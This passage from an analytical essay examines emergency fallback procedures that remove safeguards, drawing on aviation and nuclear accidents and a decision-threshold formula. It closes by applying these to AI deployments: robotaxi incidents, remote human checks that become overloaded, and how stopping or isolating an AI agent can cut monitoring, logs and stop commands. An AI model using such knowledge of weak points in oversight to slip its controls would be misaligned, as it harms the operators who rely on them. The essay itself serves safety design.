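For *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes drew on 107 reports of real aviation emergencies that crews and others voluntarily filed with a US reporting system. They classed 22 events as textbook emergencies, which usually involve a single fault that crews have practised often and for which a good checklist exists. Crews handled 19 of these well. Of the other 85 events, only six went well. The rest involved a problem with how people responded or with the materials they had to use.

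Even allowing for selective reporting and the greater difficulty of unusual emergencies, the contrast is large enough to suggest that success in textbook emergencies is a poor predictor of success in unusual ones.

### US Airways 1549: a checklist for 20,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 with 155 people on board struck a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. It came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived.

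Airbus had written its checklist for losing both engines on the assumption that the aircraft would be above 20,000 feet. This was sensible because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude, so a double failure is most likely there. Airbus had not considered writing another checklist for low altitude.

The best speed for restarting the engines was 300 knots, but FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* puts the aircraft's speed at roughly 185 to 210 knots after the bird strike, and the pilots realised they were too low to gain the rest by diving. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on restart attempts that could not have worked, because the birds had wrecked the inside of the engines. No instrument showed him the damage. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part on landing in water.

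Before calling for the checklist, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity and compressed air. This was the checklist's eleventh step, after the first attempts to restart the engines. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early had kept the aircraft in normal law, which protects against a stall. The aircraft was slow enough to activate that protection for the last 150 feet, and in the last 50 the captain pulled his stick all the way back without any risk of stalling.

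A crew that had followed the list faithfully would therefore have lost a safeguard because of the order of the steps. But the protection also weakened the captain's attempt to raise the nose before touchdown, an effect that Airbus had not included in its training courses.

A 2005 improvement to the engine checklist had caused another problem. Crews had found it difficult to jump from one procedure to another, so Airbus copied the instructions for landing in water into it. This made the checklist longer, and the copy omitted the step of switching off the ground proximity warnings, which was in the separate water-landing checklist. These warnings sound when an aircraft gets too close to the surface. On flight 1549, 15 of them sounded in the last 300 feet. They had priority over the low-speed warning and probably silenced it while the aircraft was flying well below the speed the captain intended.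 The crew had no time to reach that part of the checklist, but a crew with another minute might have had the same problem.

Training had not exposed the mismatch. The airline's simulator exercise began at 25,000 feet, and at least one engine always restarted, so the pilots never had to abandon the restart and prepare to land.

According to FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude. The investigators recommended that manufacturers provide one. They also asked for guidelines on the order of critical steps, checklist length and completion time. They suggested including a *gate*, a condition that moves the crew past steps that no longer apply, such as "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, go to step 27".

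A gate seems especially useful because it interrupts a crew absorbed in a task. The investigators compared the accident with the 1998 loss of Swissair flight 111, in which what began as a smell of smoke became a severe fire. The smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

### When a correct step suits another situation

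In one of the reports that Burian and her colleagues reviewed, a pilot described a checklist for smoke in the cockpit or cabin. One of its immediate steps was to turn off the left and right recirculation fans. This was a reasonable way to deal with smoke in flight, but on the ground the left fan provided the main cooling for the aircraft's equipment, and switching it off caused an overheat. A crew that carried out the step correctly on the ground would have removed a safeguard without any warning from the checklist.

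One remedy is to write a version of the checklist for each phase of flight, and *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* recommends covering every phase in which crews might need a procedure. But a handbook that tried to cover every combination of faults would be so thick that a crew would struggle to find the right page or remember that the page existed.

Checklist authors face a similar trade-off over length. A short checklist leaves the crew more time to fly, but under stress they may forget how a fault will affect the rest of the flight. For example, a hydraulic failure during cruise can affect the flaps, brakes and steering half an hour later. Adding reminders helps, but makes the checklist harder to finish. In 2005, no standard specified how to balance the two.

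Memory items are needed in the emergencies where recall is least reliable. Several airlines and manufacturers have therefore cut them to a minimum, which lowers the risk that a pilot will misremember a step or perform it in the wrong situation. The crew must then find the right page quickly, and electronic checklists can help by displaying it automatically and tracking completed steps.

Some emergencies leave crews almost no time to read checklists. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before they landed, largely from memory. One pilot had time to consult the printed lists only twice.

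Checklist writers also have to decide what the checklist is for. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003), a set of slides for the process industries, observes that emergency procedures generally concentrate on aircraft systems and not on the situation as a whole. A list that concentrates on a system helps the crew find and isolate the fault. With a list that concentrates on the situation, the crew tells air traffic control, prepares the cabin and heads for a runway. The second kind has an advantage when a fault may spread, because it does not depend on stopping the fault. But it can also send crews to unfamiliar airports because of false alarms.

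### Qantas 32: many faults, one procedure for each

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing away from Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris damaged the left wing and many of the aircraft's systems. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes how the cockpit screen filled with messages, most with a procedure attached. The captain flew while the first officer worked through the procedures. The crew asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to complete them, but the first pass took about 50 minutes.

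Each procedure dealt with one fault, and the crew had to judge how it fitted with the others. They began to transfer fuel as part of the engine failure procedure. When fuel system messages appeared later, they decided not to transfer any more because they no longer trusted the fuel system. One of the pilots had seen fuel streaming from the left wing. Transferring fuel is a good way to balance an intact aircraft, but in this one it might have sent more fuel to the leak.

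The crew also had to decide how to interpret steps that did not seem to work. They tried twice to discharge each of the two fire extinguisher bottles into the damaged engine, but never received confirmation that either had emptied. Simulator training seldom prepares pilots for this because, as Burian and her colleagues point out, the simulated fire normally goes out when the crew completes the checklist.

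The crew calculated the landing distance with a computer program that lengthened the distance for each failed system and added a safety allowance each time. They first entered nine failures and the maximum permitted landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier than that. The program calculated that the runway was too short and displayed "no result". When the crew entered the true weight, it calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare, because it added the allowance only once for weights above the maximum. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

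Adding a safety margin for each fault is prudent when there is one fault, but with nine, the margins added up so much that the program wrongly calculated that the runway was too short. Airbus later estimated that the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 of the 4,000 metres available if the captain had braked as hard as possible throughout. A crew that accepted the program's first result could have spent more time in a leaking aircraft looking for somewhere else to land.

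One message wrongly indicated that the crew had lost the flight envelope protections. They had lost only one, the function that automatically applies full thrust when the aircraft gets too slow. The low-energy alerts still worked, and when two sounded during the approach, the captain correctly added thrust. But a crew who took the message literally might have dismissed a genuine alert as another fault.

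On the runway, some of the pilots had just noticed that the brakes on one landing gear were at 900°C and getting hotter. When they switched off the final engine, a routine step, all but one of the cockpit displays went blank and only one radio still worked. They took some time to work out which radio it was, while fuel leaked from the wing and an engine they had tried to shut down kept running.

Five pilots were in the cockpit because a captain was being trained as an examiner and another was supervising him. ATSB credits the outcome to teamwork between the pilots and with the cabin crew. The flight is evidence that people can handle conflicting procedures, but two pilots alone would have had less attention to spare for spotting the conflicts.

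### From finding the fault to protecting the function

Nuclear operators had faced conflicting symptoms three decades earlier. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced the emergency cooling because they misread the fault. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew could protect the reactor before they knew what was wrong.

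In the version for reactors designed by Westinghouse, the crew starts with the same procedure when the reactor shuts down in an emergency or the emergency cooling starts, whatever the cause. The crew does the first few checks from memory, such as confirming that the reactor has shut down and that the safety equipment has electricity. The crew then still has to diagnose the accident, by looking for signs of particular types such as a leak, and move to the matching recovery procedure.

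Meanwhile, another person, often a technical adviser, repeatedly checks six vital functions in a fixed order:

| Priority | Vital function | What the adviser checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown | Has the chain reaction stopped? |
| 2 | Core cooling | How hot is the water leaving the fuel, and how close is it to boiling? |
| 3 | Heat removal | Do the steam generators have enough water to carry the heat away? |
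| 4 | Vessel integrity | Is the reactor vessel cooling too quickly while under pressure? |
| 5 | Containment | Are pressure, water and radiation in the surrounding building within limits? |
| 6 | Water inventory | Is there a suitable amount of water in the cooling circuit? |

For each function, a short series of yes-or-no questions leads to a colour. Green means the function is satisfactory. Red means an extreme threat, and the crew must switch from their current procedure to the one that restores that function. Orange also takes priority over the recovery procedure, but only after the adviser has checked all six functions for a red. Yellow leaves the decision to the crew.

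Suppose a crew has diagnosed a leaking steam generator tube and is following the steps for it. The adviser finds that the temperature above the fuel has passed about 650°C, which turns the core cooling status red. The crew stops those steps to restore cooling, even if nobody can explain the temperature. This check limits the harm if their diagnosis was wrong.

The new procedures give the lowest priority to too much water in the pressurizer, which had worried the operators at Three Mile Island. They also include a rule those operators lacked, which allows a crew to stop the emergency pumps only if several conditions hold at once, including that the water is safely below its boiling point and the pressure is stable or rising.

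Symptom-based procedures have drawbacks, though. Waiting for a function to deteriorate can be slower than fixing a fault that an experienced operator has already recognised. The adviser's answers can be wrong if the instrument readings are wrong. The procedures also depend on certain equipment working. If a Westinghouse plant loses all its alternating current, the crew follows a separate procedure and uses the six checks only for information, because the normal steps for restoring a function need that power.

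The vital functions can also conflict. If the steam generators run dry, the crew may have to open the relief valves on the reactor's cooling circuit and pump in emergency water. This removes the heat but deliberately creates a leak much like the one at Three Mile Island. The fixed order determines in advance which safeguard to give up, so the crew doesn't have to argue about it, but the choice may not suit every combination of faults.

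### What crews did when the cues were hidden

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested how well crews handle a familiar accident when it looks unfamiliar. In a simulated control room, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with two versions of a broken steam generator tube. The tubes separate radioactive reactor water from the clean water that turns to steam, and the crew has to find the steam generator with the broken tube and isolate it. In the plain version, radiation alarms on the steam side revealed the break. In the harder one, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same time and the radiation readings stayed normal.

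In the plain version, 13 of the 14 crews isolated the correct steam generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, only seven did so within 25 minutes. The procedure called for a radiation check, and when crews found no radiation, they moved on to instructions for other accidents. To identify the broken tube, they had to notice that the water in one steam generator was rising for no apparent reason.

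Another part of the experiment closely resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve failed to close fully. For seven crews, the indicator correctly showed that the valve was open, and all seven shut the backup valve within five minutes. For the other seven, the indicator showed that the relief valve was closed, and none shut the backup valve within that time. Five minutes is little time to infer a small leak from a slow fall in pressure, so this result does not mean that the crews would have let the reactor run dry. But after 27 years of better procedures and training, operators still did not quickly doubt an indicator light.

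Earlier American research explains what the successful crews were doing. In a 1994 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Emilie Roth and two colleagues analysed 38 simulated emergencies at two plants. These crews followed detailed symptom-based procedures, but they repeatedly had to work out what was happening because the procedures did not fully cover the situation. Some recognised that a step would not achieve its purpose and looked for another way to achieve it.

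In a later US experiment with a handful of crews, a steam generator tube broke just after the crew had begun to refill the empty generator. Refilling hid the break because the crews already expected the water level to rise. Most were late in isolating the generator. The sample is too small to give a failure rate, but the mechanism is important for cascades in general because a correct response to the first fault can hide the second.

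These experiments suggest that crews need practice in explaining readings that the procedure does not cover. They do not show that event-based procedures, which rely on crews identifying the accident first, would have done better. A crew using one would have had the same misleading cues and no independent check on the vital functions.

### Writing the lost safeguard into the step

A few procedures already state what a step does to the crew's protection. The emergency directive on frozen Airbus sensors came with a list of the functions the crew would lose. The A320 checklist for losing both engines has a step for resetting a flight control computer, with a note that this restores the speed markings and rudder trim. Under the Westinghouse procedures, crews can stop the emergency pumps when certain conditions are met, but must restart them if the water gets too close to boiling or its level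 falls too far. The restart conditions are on a page that the crew keeps in view.

The pump rule comes closest to a complete model because it covers both removing the safeguard and restoring it. We infer that every step that removes a safeguard should state what the crew loses, what will replace it in the meantime, and when and how to restore it. The first row below summarises existing practice, and the other two are suggestions based on the incidents above.

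| Step | What the crew loses | What replaces it | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the emergency pumps in a reactor | A forced supply of water to the cooling circuit | The normal supply pumps | Restart the pumps if the margin to boiling or the water level falls below a stated value |
| Turn off the recirculation fans because of smoke on the ground | The main cooling for the aircraft's equipment | Nothing, so the step needs a time limit | Turn the fans back on, or cut power to the equipment, before the limit |
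| Switch off the last engine after an emergency landing | Possibly most displays and radios | A radio that the crew has identified beforehand | Perhaps impossible, so read the brake temperatures and call the fire crew first |

Such notes would make checklists longer, and the crew of flight 1549 ran out of time to finish theirs. Checklist writers should probably add notes only to steps that remove something the crew may need before the emergency is over, and keep each note to a few words. The full explanation belongs in training. The note also has to come before the step, because otherwise the crew will read it after they have moved the switch.

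Accuracy matters as much as brevity. The Qantas message rightly warned the crew about lost protections, but it overstated the loss. Designers can check each entry by switching off the component on a test rig or in a realistic simulator and recording everything else that stops. They should repeat the test with a second system already failed, because the backup named in the note may depend on that system.

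None of the experiments described here compared checklists with and without these notes. An airline could run that comparison fairly cheaply by giving crews the smoke checklist in flight and on the ground, with half the crews using the annotated version. The useful measures would be how many crews kept the equipment cool on the ground and how many seconds the extra words added when the smoke was real and the aircraft was in the air.

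## When should an operator take, delay or reverse the fallback?

A note beside a checklist step can warn a crew which safeguards the step will remove, but the crew still has to decide whether to take it, often without being sure which fault they have. Safety researchers have argued for decades about how far operators should then trust the procedure over their own judgment, a question that fairly simple arithmetic can partly answer.

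### Blamed for following, blamed for departing

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind. When the outcome is bad, people blame operators for being inflexible if they stuck to a procedure that did not fit, or for breaking the rules if they departed from it without knowing enough about the situation.

Dekker's example is the 1998 fire on Swissair flight 111. Relying on a newspaper article, he wrote that the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, while the captain insisted on going through the smoke checklists. On this account, the crew lost their chance of landing because they followed the rules.

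The official findings, published after Dekker wrote his paper, do not support such a simple lesson. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, the fire spread so fast that the crew could not have landed safely in Halifax even if they had started trying to when they first radioed for help. They had also completed very little of any checklist. The board's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* puts the first recorded item of the general smoke checklist about 13 minutes after the pilots noticed the smell.

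The pilots thought the smoke came from the air conditioning. The investigators inferred that they considered it riskier to rush into an unfamiliar airport at night, with the cabin crew still serving a meal. Given that wrong diagnosis, their judgment was sensible. They also faced a double bind, because if the smoke had been harmless and they had crashed during a hurried landing, people would probably have asked why they skipped the checklist.

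### The case for compliance

Many safety rules exist because people died without them, and an operator who wants to skip a step may not know which accident led to it. In *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, edited by Le Coze and Journé (2024), Jean-Christophe Le Coze points out that safety improved in countries that tightened and enforced their safety laws. He finds it hard to imagine nuclear plants and airlines becoming as reliable as they are without standard procedures.

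This argument is stronger in an emergency, because surprise makes pilots worse even at drills they have practised, and inventing a new response is presumably harder than remembering an old one. The people who wrote the procedure had time, engineering data and perhaps a simulator, none of which the AirAsia crew had when somebody apparently pulled the circuit breakers.

When bad cases are rare, letting operators depart from the fallback whenever they think it does not fit can do more harm than good. The invented fallback discussed earlier is right for 999 of every 1,000 faults. Over 1,000 faults, operators who judge its fit correctly 95% of the time will probably catch the one bad case, but they will also withhold the right response about 50 times. Strict compliance is safer unless each of those mistakes does less than about a fiftieth of the harm of following the fallback in the bad case.

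Accident statistics give only limited support for following procedures. Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that people may deviate just as often when the outcome is safe.

### The case for adaptation

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how people keep imperfect systems working. Its leading figures include Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. Hollnagel uses the term Safety-I for the traditional approach of trying to stop things going wrong. Safety-II examines how things go right, including the unrecorded adjustments people make every day.

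In a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book, Woods argues that plans always have gaps and go out of date as the system changes, and that surprises occur more often than planners expect. The danger is brittleness, in which a system performs well within the conditions its designers planned for but collapses suddenly outside them. His model organisation is space shuttle mission control, where staff practised handling anomalies while expecting the next real one to match none of them.

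Dekker cites the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, where the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the rule to carry their tools everywhere. He also argues that pressure to comply makes such rare cases worse, because people who fear punishment lose time waiting for more evidence before they depart from a procedure. Woods adds that workers under this pressure hide their workarounds, so managers don't find out where the procedure fails.

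Dekker makes a good argument against relying only on procedures, but much of his evidence comes from routine work. His aircraft mechanics improvise because the right tool is missing or the aircraft has to leave in half an hour. His aircraft carriers operate safely with little written down, but they have slack that a reactor crew may lack. Neither example is much evidence of how well frightened people can invent a response in two minutes. Dekker acknowledges that how to teach this skill "remains elusive". His most concrete suggestion is "controlled shedding", in which an airline trains pilots to drop certain tasks before others when they are overloaded. This is useful adaptation, but it is planned in advance, which makes it rather like a procedure.

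### Deciding in advance who may depart

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 and contrasted the view of rules as limits imposed from above with the view of rules as something experts adapt. The two views are closer than they sound. Woods wants organisations to "plan and revise", and he notes that people need a plan to notice when events stop matching it. A white paper from NHS England (2015) likewise recommends combining Safety-I and Safety-II.

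Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zürich, suggests in Le Coze and Journé's book that the type of rule should match the uncertainty. If the correct response is known, an *action rule* should specify it, such as "close the backup valve". If the response depends on information that the crew still has to find, a *process rule* sets out how to decide, for example by comparing both engines' vibration gauges before touching a lever. If nobody can say in advance what will work, a *goal rule* sets the priority, such as keeping the reactor fuel covered with water.

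American nuclear regulation goes further and states when operators may break the rules. A provision in the eCFR, the US government's online regulations, lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect them equally well is immediately apparent. An operator with a specified licence must approve the action. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice from the regulator (NRC), explains that under a similar provision the lowest-ranking person who can approve is a licensed senior operator. Senior operators work in the control room, so the crew need not wait for headquarters.

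When the NRC was considering the original rule, Commissioner Thomas Roberts said the agency should carefully weigh the circumstances before punishing a plant for such a departure. Permission to depart is of little use to someone who expects to be punished for using it. The provision eases the double bind without letting everyone in the plant improvise freely, but the senior operator must still judge how sure to be before using it.

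### A threshold for taking the fallback

Suppose a crew must choose between taking the fallback and leaving the system alone. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is the one the fallback is for. The choice then has four possible outcomes, with these harms:

| | The suspected fault (probability *p*) | Some other fault (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fallback | *c*, the harm from losing the safeguard | *W*, the harm from losing the safeguard when the diagnosis is wrong |
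| Leave the system alone | *L*, the harm from the untreated fault | 0 |

The table assumes that the fallback fully averts *L*. The zero leaves out the other fault's harm because that harm occurs whichever choice the crew makes. *W* is usually larger than *c* because the real fault is still active, and the lost safeguard may be the one that protects against it.

The expected harm of taking the fallback is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*W*. The expected harm of leaving the system alone is *pL*. The crew should act if the first is smaller:

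*pc* + (1 − *p*)*W* < *pL*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *W* < *p*(*L* − *c* + *W*), so the crew should act if

*p* > *W* / (*L* − *c* + *W*)

The crew gains *L* − *c* by acting on a correct diagnosis and loses *W* by acting on a wrong one. If *c* is as large as *L*, the threshold reaches 1 and the fallback is never worth taking.

With invented values of *L* = 100, *c* = 10 and *W* = 60, the threshold is 60 / 150, or 0.40. If a replacement for the safeguard is ready, such as a second alarm on its own battery, and it lowers *c* to 5 and *W* to 10, the threshold falls to 10 / 105, or about 0.10. A crew who think there is a 25% chance that they have the suspected fault should hold off in the first case and act in the second. Installing the spare alarm months earlier therefore makes the decision easier, even though the crew's diagnosis is no better.

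Doctors have used this reasoning since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *The threshold model revisited* gives a general form in which each of the four outcomes has a value, and the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so harmful. They usually weigh this intuitively, and a control room crew would have to do the same. The formula is more useful to whoever writes the procedure, who can estimate the harms in advance and decide whether one alarm is enough or the crew needs a second cue.

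### What the formula leaves out

The fallback may not avert all the harm, especially if the crew takes it late. With the first set of invented numbers, if it would now avert only half of *L*, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If it would avert only a tenth, acting is not justified even if the diagnosis is certain. The Swissair crew were probably in this position without knowing it, because the fire was already sustaining itself by the time they saw smoke. Delay can improve the diagnosis but make the fallback less useful. The 737 MAX cutout, for example, helped much less once the stabiliser had moved a long way.

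The formula also covers only acting or not acting, but the crew could often check first. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what you do. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a check is right 90% of the time, whichever fault is present. With the first set of numbers, the expected harm is 35 if the crew acts immediately and 12.5 if they check and follow the result, before counting the delay. If a real fault does 10 more units of harm each minute, the delay adds an expected 5 units per minute, so the check is worth doing if it takes less than four and a half minutes.

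If the crew is already 95% sure, they should act without the same check, because a negative result would lower their estimate only to about 68%, which is still high enough to act. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the corresponding thresholds in medicine. A doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. For the crew, even a check that takes no time is useful only if *p* starts between about 7% and 86%.

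*W* should be higher for steps that cannot be undone, because a crew that can restore the safeguard quickly loses it only for a short time. If quick restoration lowers *W* from 60 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 0.05. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, so it is not always the more cautious choice.

The hardest value to estimate is *p*. A plant may have records of how often a common alarm was genuine, but it may have none for a rare cascade. A range can still be enough to decide. If *W* could be anywhere from 30 to 120, the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.57, so a crew who are at least 70% sure should act wherever *W* falls in that range. If their range for *p* straddles the threshold, the formula isn't enough to decide, and they should look for a step that limits the damage from being wrong. They should do the same if they suspect a fault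 that nobody has listed.

### Habits for a crew that cannot calculate

The first habit is to *try a reversible step first*, if one exists and the fault allows time. For example, throttling an engine back is easier to undo than shutting it down. But undoing a step must restore the lost function, and on AirAsia 8501 restoring the power did not do that. A procedure should call a step reversible only if someone has tested the reversal with the system running, preferably under the conditions in which a crew would need it.

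A reversible step also gives the crew evidence if they decide beforehand what result would count against their diagnosis. Suppose again that *p* is 0.5. If the diagnosis is right, the symptom will stop after the step nine times in ten, and if it is wrong, the symptom will stop by coincidence twice in ten. If the symptom continues, the probability that the diagnosis is right falls to about 11%, which is below the first threshold of 0.40, so the crew should restore the safeguard if the harms have not changed. If the symptom stops, the probability rises to about 82%, and they should leave the step in place but keep looking, because the Kegworth crew were misled when their symptom stopped.

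The A321 crew did this well when they switched off one data unit, saw no change and switched it back on. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently restored electric power while the original fault was still active, and the software lowered the nose again. Before reversing a fallback, a crew should therefore consider what the fault will do once power is restored. If that would be unacceptable, they need another way to replace the lost function.

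The second habit is to *confirm with an independent cue*. Two readings are independent only if the same failure is unlikely to make both wrong, which was not true of the A321's two frozen sensors. On Swissair 111, the pilots had to judge the source of the smoke by sight and smell, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada considers unreliable for telling air-conditioning smoke from electrical smoke. They had no report of smoke in the passenger cabin, but the airflow above the ceiling could hide a fire from people there too. A detector above the ceiling would have given a useful cue, but the aircraft did not have one and regulations did not require it.

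The third is to *name who may stop or restore*. *Stop authority* is permission to halt an operation without first asking a superior. Under the formula, weak evidence is enough to stop when a mistaken stop would do little harm, so it seems reasonable to give many people stop authority in those cases. Where stopping removes a safeguard, a second person should confirm the step if there is time. A named person should also be responsible for restoring, since everyone may otherwise assume that someone else is doing it. That person needs a deputy and a way to reach the controls.

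The captain of Swissair 111 was also an instructor. In his smoke exercises, the pilot reading the checklist had to tell the pilot flying which services they were about to lose before turning the selector. The FAA (2022) lists among the investigators' findings that the airline's checklist did not tell crews to have the cabin emergency lights turned on before they switched off the cabin's electrical supply. On the accident flight those lights went out, though a switch at the senior flight attendant's station would have restored them. Aviation Today's *Safety From Diversion to Desperation* (2003) reports that switching off the supply also stopped the ventilation fans, and that smoke that had been flowing towards the back of the aircraft then moved towards the cockpit. By then a different choice could not have saved the aircraft, but losing the lights or the fans could matter in a smaller fire.

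The last habit is to *set a time to review*. The right threshold changes as the emergency develops. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes a similar change in medicine, where a doctor's threshold for treatment shifts as the patient gets better or worse. The review should come before the crew next loses an option, such as when it becomes too late to turn back or a backup battery runs out. At the review, the crew should ask whether the evidence still favours the same fault, whether the replacement for the safeguard is still working, and whether they can still reverse the step. At Torrance, managers kept the refinery unit in standby for two days with one barrier left. If they had set a review time, they would at least have had to decide again.

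All four habits take time, so for a fault that develops within seconds, somebody has to weigh the harms in advance and turn the decision into a memory item or an automatic response.

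## Which fallback actions in AI deployments can remove safeguards?

A self-driving car may have less than a second to respond to a fault, so its programmers choose the fallback in advance. Operators of other AI systems often have more time, but they choose from the same few fallbacks. They can stop the system, restore an earlier version, switch to another model, bypass a broken filter, cut the network connection or hand the work to people. Each of these can remove a safeguard. The best-documented cases come from robotaxis, ordinary software and medicine, so some of the risks for AI models and agents are still inferred rather than observed.

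| Fallback | What may go with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Clear roads for emergency services, or the completion of a half-finished task | Documented for robotaxis, reasoned for AI agents |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Recent repairs, and filters that match the newer version | Documented for trading software, reasoned for AI models |
| Switch to another model or provider | Filters, logs and monitoring set up for the first one, and spare capacity | Overload documented for a website, the rest reasoned |
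| Bypass a failed filter | The filter's protection | Documented as a design, with the harm reasoned |
| Isolate the system from the network | Remote monitoring, logs and stop commands | Documented for a social network, reasoned for AI systems |
| Hand the work to people | Practised staff, and enough of them | One disputed medical study, and the robotaxis again |

### A robotaxi that moved when it should have stayed still

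On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software could then either keep the taxi where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the taxi over. The pedestrian was still under it. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

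Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the pedestrian was safer while the car stood still, and pulling over removed that protection. The manoeuvre was meant for a different fault with similar symptoms. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear in front of the car would probably have known not to move, but the taxi had no driver and its software started the manoeuvre automatically.

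Cruise paused its driverless service later that month. Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software so that they would stay stopped in similar cases.

In its early contacts with some regulators, Cruise disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. That account made the fallback look successful. According to Cruise's later summary of an outside law firm's review, staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging to officials but did not point it out aloud. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Whatever the intent, other companies cannot learn from a harmful fallback if the account leaves it out.

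### A fleet that stopped and waited for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests a check from remote staff before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

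According to Waymo's account, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, its cars coped well early in the blackout, but as they met more dark junctions they sent more and more requests to remote staff and overloaded them. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In other cases the backlog of requests delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

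A check like this can work well up to a certain load and then fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. In a small power cut, 30 requests arrive each minute and hardly any cars wait. In a large one, with the same rule and the same staff, 60 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next to join the queue will wait 15 minutes.

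The real queue may have been worse than this, because a stalled car can block others, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures from that night. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than understaffing alone.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure that city officials took from Waymo's data. One car could have stopped several times, so this figure may exceed the number of cars that stalled.

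SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at a state hearing in January described the obstructions as a "small number of instances". The number was small, but it is a poor measure of the harm because a single obstruction can delay an ambulance.

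Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right, because a car that waits for a person's approval is behaving cautiously, and only someone looking at the whole fleet could see that there might be too few people to give those approvals. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot tell how close those operators usually are to their limit.

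Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for this condition, because a car that stops in a lane open to traffic may not be safe. Waymo's second fallback that evening was better in this respect, because the company paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

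Waymo has since changed the first fallback. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting the remote staff. This should prevent the backlog, but it removes the human check when cars will meet the most dark junctions. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo should be able to find in its records.

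Stopping an AI agent can also leave its work half done and remove evidence or monitoring. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one company's database to another's, and someone stops it after it has deleted a record from the first but before it has written it to the second. A single database can automatically undo an incomplete transaction, but an agent working across several services may have no such protection. Stopping the agent may also erase whatever it held in memory, which investigators might need, and shut down any monitoring software on the same machine. These risks are inferred from how such software works, and they are a reason to store the logs elsewhere beforehand rather than to leave a dangerous agent running.

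### Restoring an earlier version

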